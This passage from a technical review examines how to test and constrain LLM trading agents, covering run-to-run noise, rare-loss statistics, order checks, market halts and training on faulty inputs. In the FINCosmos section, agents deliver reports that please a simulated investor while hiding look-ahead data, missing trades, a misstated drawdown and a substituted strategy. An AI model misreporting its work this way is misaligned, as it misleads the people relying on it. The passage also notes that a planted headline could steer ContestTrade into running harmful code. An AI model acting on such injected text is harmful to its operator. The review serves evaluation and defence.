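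Other tasks show far less variation. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times each on 150 cases that required the right tool call. Depending on the model, only 0.7% to 2.7% of cases changed between right and wrong across its ten runs. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as putting labels around the request, changed many more individual results. About as many cases began to pass as began to fail, so the average score hardly moved, and a tester who compared only averages would have missed the changes.

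Wang and Saxena's GPT-4o-mini agent never changed its decision in 150 repeated clean runs, so a trading agent can also be very stable. Evaluators therefore have to measure the variation in the particular agent they are testing rather than use a figure from another model or task. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) suggests repeating a test ten or more times on fixed inputs to set a baseline.

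### Subtracting the ordinary variation

Suppose a tester follows the paired-run procedure on 200 scenarios, with two clean runs and one perturbed run of each. The two clean runs differ in 12 scenarios (6%). The first clean run and the perturbed run differ in 30 (15%). The excess is 9 percentage points, with a rough 95% margin of error of 6 points:

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.06

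The perturbation therefore probably raised the flip rate by 3 to 15 points. Without the second clean run, the tester would have attributed all 30 changes to the perturbation. With only 50 scenarios and the same percentages, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way, and the tester couldn't rule out chance.

This margin is rough because it treats the two comparisons as separate samples, although both use the same first run. If that run produced an unusual decision, the other two runs will probably both differ from it. Suppose 8 of the 12 scenarios that changed between clean runs are also among the 30 that changed under the perturbation. Those 8 cancel out, leaving 22 that changed only under the perturbation and 4 that changed only between clean runs. The excess is still 9 points, but the margin shrinks to about 5 points.

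Subtraction can also hide a real effect when a decision is close. If an agent buys in half of its clean runs and holds in the other half, two clean runs differ half the time. If a typo then makes it hold every time, a clean run and a perturbed run also differ half the time, so the excess is zero even though the typo has stopped every purchase. Running each version ten times and counting the purchases would reveal the effect.

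### Rare large losses

AI agents' failures often have very uneven consequences. Most do little harm, but a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). A test of ordinary size can easily miss the catastrophic ones.

If an agent places no harmful order in 200 tests, its true rate of harmful orders could still be well above zero. With a rate of p, the chance of seeing none is:

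(1 − p)²⁰⁰

If an agent places no harmful orders in about 200 tests with faulty inputs, its true rate of harmful orders could still be as high as 1.5% per faulty input, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent that receives five faulty inputs on each of 250 trading days handles 1,250 a year, so at that rate it would place about 19 harmful orders a year. Lowering the upper limit to one a year would take roughly 3,750 tests without a harmful order.

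Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble the faults the agent will meet. For example, testing an agent on two hundred versions of the same typo gives almost no information about how it will handle a frozen price feed.

An average taken from too few tests can also miss rare, expensive faults. Suppose 999 faults in every 1,000 cost $5 and the other one costs $15,000. The average cost is $20, but a tester who tries 200 faults has an 82% chance of never seeing an expensive one, and would then report an average of $5.

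Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on general tasks, running each task five times. They score safety by combining how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

On customer-service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of their overall reliability average, because averaging would make an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% look fine.

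The safety score can hide the same problem. Severity runs from 0.25 (minor) to 1 (serious), so an agent with minor violations in 40% of tasks scores 0.9, the same as an agent with serious violations in 10%. A customer with money at stake would want to see frequency and severity separately.

### Comparing the scores

Several scores are useful for a trading agent, and each misses something:

| Score | How to calculate it | What it misses |
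|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of decisions that change, compared with the share between clean runs | How much money each change puts at risk |
| Size of the wrong order | Difference from the right order, as a share of the account | Whether later trades repeat the error or correct it |
| Breach of limits | Share of runs in which an order or holding exceeds the customer's limits | Wrong orders that stay within the limits |
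| Worst loss | Largest loss in any run, beyond the loss in the matching clean run | Larger losses that a longer test might find |
| Time to notice the fault | Time from the first bad input to the first correct warning | False warnings when nothing is wrong |
| Over-abstention | Share of clean runs in which the agent declines a trade it should make | Harm from the trades it does make |

In the earlier example, a $20 price for a $50 stock made the agent buy 250 shares instead of 100. A flip rate based only on direction misses this error, but the size of the wrong order is:

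|250 − 100| × $50 / $20,000 = 37.5% of the account

The order also breaches the customer's 25% limit. If the stock then falls 10%, the agent loses $1,250 instead of $500, so the fault costs $750. If the stock rises 10%, the agent gains an extra $750, but the order was just as wrong.

Worst losses are hard to compare between tests with different numbers of runs, since the worst of 1,000 runs will usually be worse than the worst of 50. The average loss in the worst 5% of runs depends less on the number of runs.

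The time to notice a fault needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because an agent that warns about everything will notice every fault at once. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, shows how misleading detection alone can be. Xue gave two models records of an agent's actions, some from trading and some from other tool use, and asked them to report any broken rules:

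| Result | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Found both broken rules, when there were two | 78 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| Reported a problem in a clean record | 98 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Gave exactly the right answer, across all records | 29 of 300 | 108 of 300 |

DeepSeek looks far better on the first row, but as a monitor it would raise a warning about nearly every clean record.

### Why return misleads

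Return, the most familiar score for a trader, combines the effects of the agent's errors with those of later market movements. In TradeTrap, one agent earned more with a false account record than with a correct one.

Return also takes many runs to measure. GPT-5.2's returns in AlphaForgeBench spanned about 25 points over five identical runs, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 10. If a fault lowered return by 3 points, a tester would need about 85 runs with the fault and 85 without it just to bring the margin of error down to 3 points. All those runs would still cover the same stretch of market history. The size of a wrong order doesn't depend on later prices, so a tester can usually measure it with far fewer runs.

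An inactive agent can also look robust. In Xue's trading experiment, a DeepSeek model held cash throughout 358 of 360 simulations. It had almost no losses or trading costs, whatever the conditions. Xue recommends reporting an agent's trading activity alongside any measure of its robustness.

### One decision or a whole month

A single-decision test resets the account before each scenario, which makes the cause of an error clear but can't show what the agent does next. After buying 150 shares too many, one agent might sell them the following morning at $49 and lose $150. Another might read the same false price again and buy more.

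A closed-loop test, in which each decision changes the account for the next one, shows whether the agent recovers from a mistake or repeats it. It would reveal the full harm of an account record that has stopped updating, which a test of a single decision can't. But random variation also builds up over successive decisions.

Xue's trading experiment was designed to measure how much harsher trading conditions reduced returns. Five DeepSeek and GLM models traded two invented assets for 24 days in two simulators. One simulator filled every order immediately and in full, while the other delayed orders, limited their size relative to trading volume and charged more slippage.

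Comparing separate runs gave unclear results. The models made the same decisions throughout in only 89 of 450 pairs of runs (19.8%), and all 89 came from the model that hardly ever traded. In 61% of the pairs that diverged, the first replies already differed, before the simulator could have had any effect.

Xue therefore saved each model's replies and ran them through both simulators. With the decisions fixed, the harsher simulator lowered the return by 1.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 2.3), about a tenth of the 16.4% that the models earned on average with immediate fills.

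This kind of replay measures the cost of a fixed set of decisions, but it can't show how an agent would adapt, because it keeps using the saved replies even when the account no longer matches the one the model was given. If an order fails to fill, for example, a live agent might cancel it, but the replay continues unchanged. Replay also didn't settle which model was best. When Xue resampled the ten sets of simulated prices, the full ranking stayed the same only 26% to 76% of the time, depending on the setting. Prices also rose in every simulation, so the 1.7 points may not apply to a falling market.

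For a bad input, a tester can replay the saved orders to measure their direct cost, then do a closed-loop run to see whether the agent's later decisions reduce or add to that cost.

### Markets that react to orders

Most backtests use historical prices, which stay the same however much the agent buys or sells. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) identifies this as a key weakness and describes an alternative, a simulated market in which other trading programs respond to the agent's orders. However, nobody can be sure the simulated traders behave like real ones.

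Historical prices are usually good enough for measuring the damage from a small mistaken order in a heavily traded stock, but large or repeated mistakes can change the price. For example, a faulty input might make an agent buy 1,000 shares of Norwell Pumps when sellers are offering 300 at $50.00, 300 at $50.20 and 400 at $50.50. The shares cost $50,260, but a backtest that fills the whole order at $50.00 records a cost of $50,000. The purchase also raises the latest price by 1%, to $50.50, and other agents will see the rise and may act on it. The backtest misses this effect because it takes the next price from the historical record, regardless of what the agent bought.

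A tester can measure this effect in a market simulator. *ABIDES* (2019) describes an experiment that adds one trader, who places a single large order at 10 a.m., such as 10% of the shares on offer, and records how the price responds. A tester could use the same set-up to compare the order an agent places after seeing a false price with the one it places when its inputs are correct. The result would depend on how the simulated traders behave, so it is better to report a range of losses from several versions of the market than a single figure.

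### Failures that look like success

Checking an agent's work by reading its report is risky, as *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found with some of the newest models in any of these tests. Agents had to build and backtest a trading strategy for a simulated investor, played by another language model, who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Each agent had to find its own data, use nothing from after a set date, and deliver its results. No agent placed real orders.

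The study covered 150 sessions with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, each in its developer's coding agent, and with Opus 5.5 without tools. How many sessions succeeded depended entirely on who did the grading:

| Grading method | Sessions that passed |
|---|---|
| The simulated investor was satisfied | 35 (23%) |
| The investor was satisfied, and so was a judging model | 17 (11%) |
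| The work also passed checks by ordinary code | 0 |

In 29 of the 35 sessions that satisfied the investor, the agent didn't supply the trades or prices needed to recalculate its returns. In 15, it used data from after the cutoff date, or it recorded trades as filled before the signal that triggered them. In 15, it built a different strategy from the one the investor wanted. Some sessions had more than one of these faults.

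In one session, Kimi reported a maximum drawdown of 18.96%, citing the account values it had delivered. Those values show a drawdown of 21.91%, which is past the 20% at which the investor wanted to stop. The agent also picked stocks that had been rising, when the investor wanted ones that had recently fallen.

The judging model's grades agreed closely with those of two human experts (a kappa of 0.87), but it graded the conversation and the report, where many of these errors don't show. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends combining judging models with rule-based checks, since in finance a wrong value passed to a tool can matter more than how fluent the answer is. For a trading agent, ordinary code can recalculate the holdings, losses and drawdown from the broker's records.

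None of the 150 sessions passed, partly because the rules were strict. Nearly every session failed two completeness checks, and without those checks 2 would have passed. A five-minute limit also cut off 70% of the agents' turns. But the main finding doesn't depend on these rules, because 33 of the 35 sessions that satisfied the investor had at least one of the three serious faults. A Claude agent that kept notes on its graded attempts eventually passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task, so the tasks were possible.

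### Scoring agents by risk

*Standard Benchmarks Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should judge financial agents first by their risks and only then by their performance. For the paper's first version, Chen and colleagues reviewed eight tests of financial models and found that only one took account of risks such as invented facts, old data and manipulation. Some of the others reported drawdown and volatility, but an agent's drawdown on clean inputs doesn't show how much it would lose on a frozen feed.

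Chen and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that standard tests already identify capable models and make them easy to compare. They accept that these tests are a useful baseline, but point out that a model can score well and still fail when someone gives it misleading text. The second is that developers can contain the risks with filters, further training and other safeguards. This objection is stronger for trading, because a cap on order size works however the model behaves. But safeguards can be faulty too, like the limit on Nvidia shares that could never take effect, so they also need testing.

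The argument is more convincing than the experiment in the first version. Five models, now old, gave risk scores to existing records of agents' actions, already labeled safe or unsafe. The unsafe records mostly got worse scores, but on banking and payment tasks, DeepSeek-R1 gave the safe records an average of 35.0 for vulnerability to late or corrupted data and the unsafe ones 15.8, where a higher score means more risk. Scores based on an agent's orders would be more reliable than another model's opinion of them.

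*From Tasks to Teams*, a later framework for teams of agents, reports separate risk scores instead of a single total, so a good result on one risk is less likely to hide a bad result on another.

Chen and colleagues also propose a "safety budget" as a main test of success. For a customer with $20,000, the budget might cap the loss from any one faulty input at $500 and allow no more than one in 1,000 faulty inputs to lead to a breach of the customer's limits. Suppose one agent earns 9% on clean inputs but loses an extra $750 on a single false price, while another earns 6% and never loses more than an extra $300. The first agent is over budget, so it fails despite its higher return. The second still has to meet the limit on breaches, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 faulty inputs without a breach.

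## Limits outside the model and training on noisy inputs

A customer with a loss budget can enforce it with ordinary code that checks each order before it reaches the broker and stops trading when losses grow. A developer can also train the model on faulty inputs so that it makes fewer mistakes. Some of the evidence on such code comes from trading systems, but the training studies used agents built for other jobs.

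### The tenfold price error, check by check

In the earlier example, the feed showed $5.00 for a $50.00 stock, and an agent that meant to invest $5,000 of its $20,000 ordered 1,000 shares. When the feed showed $20.00, it ordered 250. Suppose the harness can also get the broker's current price. Common checks would then treat the two orders as follows:

| Check | $5.00 shown, 1,000 shares | $20.00 shown, 250 shares |
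|---|---|---|
| Price is a positive number in dollars | Passes | Passes |
| Price is less than a minute old | Passes | Passes |
| Price is within 20% of the last close | Stopped | Stopped |
| Cash and holdings match the broker's records | Passes | Passes |
| Order is worth at most $5,000 at the feed's price | Passes | Passes |
| Order is worth at most $5,000 at the broker's price | Stopped | Stopped |
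| Order is for at most 300 shares | Stopped | Passes |
| Account has lost less than 3% today | Passes | Passes |
| No sudden fall in the feed's price | Stopped | Stopped |

The checks that both orders pass still help against other faults, such as blank fields, frozen feeds and holdings that never update. But a cap calculated from the feed's price contains the same error as the order. At the feed's price of $5.00 a share, 1,000 shares appear to cost exactly the permitted $5,000.

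The broker's current price is also better than the last close for telling an error from a stock split. After a real ten-for-one split, the broker's price would also be about $5.00, so the order would pass. The comparison won't catch an error if the broker and the feed get their prices from the same faulty supplier.

A loss cap limits losses only after the purchase. It would stop trading once the account had lost $600, which would happen after a 4.8% fall in the accidental $12,500 position or a 12% fall in the intended one.

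Small errors can pass every check. A customer might tell an agent to buy $5,000 of a stock after a 2% fall. If the stock is unchanged at $50.00 but the feed shows $48.80, the instruction will trigger. An agent that states its order in dollars will then buy the right amount, even though the price never fell and the customer did not want the purchase.

### Controls in published designs

Wang and Saxena rated the 15 academic designs in their review on how well each could notice an approaching crash, react to it, contain losses and recover. They gave no credit in 39 of the 60 ratings and full credit in none. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. The ratings are based on what the papers describe, and a running system could have controls that its paper leaves out.

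The released code often lacked features described in the papers, and none of it enforces limits outside the model. TradingAgents has a stop-loss field, but the model fills it in as part of a written report. FinAgent's stop-loss belongs to a strategy that its program never runs. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its release contains neither. A builder who read only the papers could assume that these limits were active.

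The released code did better than the paper on 21 of 63 ratings and worse on three. Ten of the 21 improvements were on security measures and arose only because the released code can't place orders.

The audit also found that ContestTrade runs Python code written by the model directly on the operator's computer, a risk that no order check would catch. The model reads news and social media in the same prompt, so a planted headline could lead it to write and run harmful code.

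Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the code in three runs, which agreed on 56 of the 63 ratings. A separate reading of the code settled the other seven.

### Halts and loss limits in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena then added three controls to FARSIGHT's simulated market:

- A halt freezes new orders for ten minutes when the price falls unusually fast within a minute. It needs no model call.
- Hard limits cap each holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, measured at the broker's prices.
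- A second-source rule lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Controls | False headline | Moderate sale by another trader | Large sale by another trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
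| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Same market without agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt was the most useful single control because it worked regardless of what had started the selling. The second-source rule was better against the false headline but did nothing when agents were reacting to falling prices. With hard limits alone, 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because the agents sold before they had lost any money.

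The loss limit stops an agent from trading but doesn't sell its shares. When Wang and Saxena used a stop-loss that sold at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stops, and those sales triggered more. The danger comes from hundreds of accounts with similar triggers in a thinly traded stock, and one customer's stop-loss in a heavily traded stock wouldn't have this effect.

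False alarms were fairly common. In an hour with no shock, the halt triggered an average of 0.6 times with DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents, whose trading moved the price more. A looser threshold reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5 while keeping most of the protection.

Wang and Saxena also conclude that a halt doesn't trap investors in a falling stock. In the earlier test with true bad news, owners of agents without controls ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held. But a comparison with holding doesn't measure what investors lose when they can't sell. If a stock kept falling all day, an agent that sold in the morning would do better than one that a halt had stopped from selling.

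### When a failure removes an action

Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, describe Steward, a system of nine model roles that traded US stocks and funds in a $100,000 paper account from April 8 to September 10, 2026. Its general rule is that a failure removes an action and never adds one:

| What goes wrong | What Steward does |
|---|---|
| An analyst's report has an invalid format | Drops the report |
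| The model that chooses positions fails | Ends the session without placing orders |
| The model that reviews risk fails | Rejects the whole plan |
| The model that reviews existing holdings fails | Sells nothing, but leaves stop orders at the broker |
| The planned purchase price is more than 5% from the market price | Skips the purchase |

The last check would have stopped both orders in the price example, provided the market price was correct. Selling nothing after a failure is reasonable only because the stop orders at the broker stay active.

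Steward departs from the rule after a 3% loss in one day, when code cancels pending purchases and sells everything. This could be dangerous if the loss weren't real. In a $20,000 account with 100 shares of the $50 stock, a price misreported as $5.00 because of a misplaced decimal point would look like a loss of $4,500, or 22.5% of the account. If the code used that price, it would sell all the customer's holdings. Steward's code never had to sell everything during the five months.

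The models in Steward also have little control over order size. They choose a stock and a target percentage of the portfolio, and code calculates the number of shares. Code then blocks any purchase that has no stop-loss, uses borrowed money or would take one stock above 20% of the account. A model reviews the plan afterwards, but can't approve anything the code has blocked.

To test these rules without any language model, Feng and colleagues applied them to stocks picked by simple formulas between 2015 and 2026:

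| How the stocks were picked | Worst drawdown without the rules | With the rules | Annual return without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (median of 50 runs) | 37% | 28% | 17% | 14% |
| By recent price gains | 61% | 33% | 61% | 41% |

The stock list dates from 2026, which favours companies that had already done well, so only the differences between results are informative. For the stocks with recent gains, nearly all the protection against losses came from selling everything after a 3% loss. Without that rule, the worst drawdown was 60%.

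Selling after a loss helped in this backtest, which used historical prices that don't react to sales. It caused collapses in FARSIGHT, where sales move the simulated prices, so a rule that works for one account can fail when many accounts use it.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether the numbers in the models' reasoning came from their inputs. They could trace 99.9% of 254,094 numbers to the inputs, the prompt or a calculation, and only three seemed to be invented. A harness could run a similar check before each order, but a strict version would have flagged about 10,000 numbers, nearly all of which came from legitimate calculations. The check would also accept a false price if it appeared in the inputs.

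### Code, agent and operator in AllPath

AllPath, the personal trading agent described earlier, divides its checks among code, the agent and a human operator. Code caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day. Each night, the agent reviews its own trading without access to tools that can place orders, and it may propose changes to its strategies. The operator judges whether a proposal makes sense.

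Code accepts the agent's change to a strategy file only if the file hasn't changed since the agent read it and the version number has gone up. The agent can't change who has to approve its trades or whether a strategy is active.

Zhang and Li tried two ways of approving these changes. From August 11 to 27, the operator decided on each one, accepting four and rejecting two. Both rejected proposals had passed the code's checks. Under both, the system would have bought semiconductor shares after a rise, and the operator expected the price to fall back. From then until October 2, code alone approved the changes from the nightly reviews. It rejected none of the 56, but the operator later removed 11 of the 19 trading rules those changes had added, after a median of eight days.

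Zhang and Li point out that a removed rule wasn't necessarily a bad one. The operator co-wrote the paper, and the account held simulated money. Still, the code could check only whether a change was well formed, and the operator disagreed with many changes that passed.

Each layer also found faults that the others had missed. Code rejected the price that wasn't a finite number, the agent noticed that its limit on Nvidia shares could never take effect, and the operator discovered that the stop-losses were off. But human review was slow. The six decisions in the first period took a median of 8.8 hours, and up to 80.7 hours over a weekend. That delay may be acceptable for a change of strategy but is far too slow for a stop-loss.

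### Rejected orders and the 99.9% figure

DX Terminal Pro, the live memecoin market, checked every order the model proposed before sending it. Its code rejected malformed tool calls and confirmed that the token was on the permitted list, that the account had enough money and that the trade stayed within the customer's limits on size and slippage. The account's software also prevented the agent from withdrawing money or changing the customer's settings.

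Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid submitted transactions settled. This figure excludes outputs that the checks rejected, and they don't report how many there were. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 trades, the checks reject 100, and 899 of the remaining 900 settle. The settlement rate would be 99.9%, even though the checks rejected a tenth of the model's proposals.

A trade can also settle without being sensible. In the pre-launch test, some agents sold DOGPANTS even though its holders were due compensation, and their orders had a valid token and amount.

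A cap on each trade doesn't limit total spending, either. Customers could set the maximum trade as low as 5% of the available ether. At that setting, an agent that made 12 purchases in an hour would still spend 46% of the ether it started with (1 − 0.95¹²). A cap on daily purchases or on the size of a holding would stop this.

### Checks that block a necessary sale

A check can increase a loss if it prevents the agent from closing a position. Suppose an agent holds 100 shares bought at $50, and bad news pushes the price down to $38. A price band of 20% rejects the new price as an error, and the harness blocks the sale. If the stock then falls to $30, the check has cost the customer another $800.

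Zhang and Li avoid part of this problem by exempting trades that close an option position from any cap on value. The cap on daily trades still applies, so an agent that has used up its trades might be unable to close a position.

A broader exemption could cover any order that makes a position smaller, but the harness has to get the position's size from the broker. Otherwise, the exemption would allow the repeated sales that a false account record can cause. A sale should therefore pass only up to the number of shares the broker reports the account holds. The exemption also has to cover purchases that reduce a short position.

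### Rules for trading algorithms

Regulators already require many of these checks at conventional trading firms. As Wang and Saxena note, the US market-access rule (Rule 15c3-5) makes brokers block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, also covers apparent duplicates and orders with implausible prices or sizes.

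The credit limits mainly protect the broker and the market, so a customer still needs a separate cap on the size of each position.

The SEC's first case under the rule concerned Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. On August 1, 2012, Knight began using new order software but had failed to install it on one of its eight servers. A setting meant for the new software activated an old function on that server, which broke customers' orders into smaller ones. Knight had earlier moved the code that signaled to this function that an order was complete, so the function kept sending more orders.

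Knight sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's 2013 order. A stuck account record caused a similar loop in TradeTrap. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

In the European Union, the regulation RTS 6 requires firms that use trading algorithms to check orders before sending them. Firms must also be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately. They must test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before using it, and run stress tests with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. These stress tests show whether the system can handle heavy traffic, but not what a language model does with one false price. The requirements don't apply to private customers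 who connect their own agents.

Wang and Saxena also cite two official statements from 2026 that address AI agents directly. In mid-2026, the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI agents at registered brokerages. Neither statement sets a new requirement. In a survey the paper cites, 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

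### Training on faulty inputs

Limits in code reduce the cost of a model's mistakes but don't make the model better at handling bad inputs. Zhou and colleagues tried to improve the model itself with ToolRL-DR, a training method they tested alongside AgentRobustBench. They took an existing method that rewards correct tool calls and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with altered ones. The changes included typos, duplicate tools and misleading claims about cost or speed, but no timeouts or other errors while a tool was running.

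They trained a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and compared it with the same model trained on clean examples:

| Measure | Trained on clean examples | Trained on altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Loss from misleading cost or speed claims | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Loss from errors while running | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

The last row is the most surprising because the model recovered about 27% of the accuracy it had been losing to these errors, even though the training examples contained none of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep trying after a setback.

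After an error, the model trained on clean examples failed 808 times, giving up in 380 cases and making a wrong tool call in 428. After training on altered examples, it failed 702 times, giving up in about 240 cases and making a wrong call in about 462. Fewer failures are an improvement when the tool only looks up a price, but a model that tries again instead of stopping could do more harm when the tool places orders.

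In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained larger Qwen3 models on longer tasks with simulated customers. In some practice runs, they made the customers' requests vague or contradictory, or made the tools fail or return incomplete or misleading replies. When a model did nearly as well with this noise as without it, they made the noise harder to handle and added it to more runs, up to half of the total.

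These are the average success rates of the 32-billion-parameter model on two kinds of customer-service task:

| Tasks | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, noisy | 37.7% | 43.2% |
| Retail, clean | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Airline, noisy | 39.0% | 46.0% |
| Airline, clean | 46.5% | 49.5% |

The gains are larger on noisy tasks, and performance on clean tasks didn't suffer. Chen and colleagues tested the models on AgentNoiseBench, whose faults closely match those used in training, so part of the improvement probably comes from practice on similar faults. ToolRL-DR's result on running errors is better evidence that training can help with new kinds of fault, although it comes from a much smaller model and simpler tasks.

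The studies also differ on how much noise to use in training. When tested with noise on food-delivery tasks, the smaller of Chen and colleagues' two models scored 21.5% after training on a mix of clean and noisy runs, 16.0% after training without noise and 13.3% after training only on noisy runs. Zhou and colleagues altered every training example without lowering accuracy on clean tasks. Each of their examples contained a fixed change and required a correct tool call, whereas faults in a long task can accumulate until the model rarely succeeds and has little to learn from.

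Neither method teaches a model when to stop. Zhou and colleagues rewarded correct tool calls, and Chen and colleagues rewarded completed tasks. A version for trading would need to include unsolvable practice tasks, reward the model for placing no order on them and explaining why, and penalize repeated orders.

Most retail customers can't retrain the models behind their agents, but they or their software providers can add limits in code. Even a retrained model would need those limits, because the larger Qwen3 model still failed more than half of the noisy retail tasks after training with noise.
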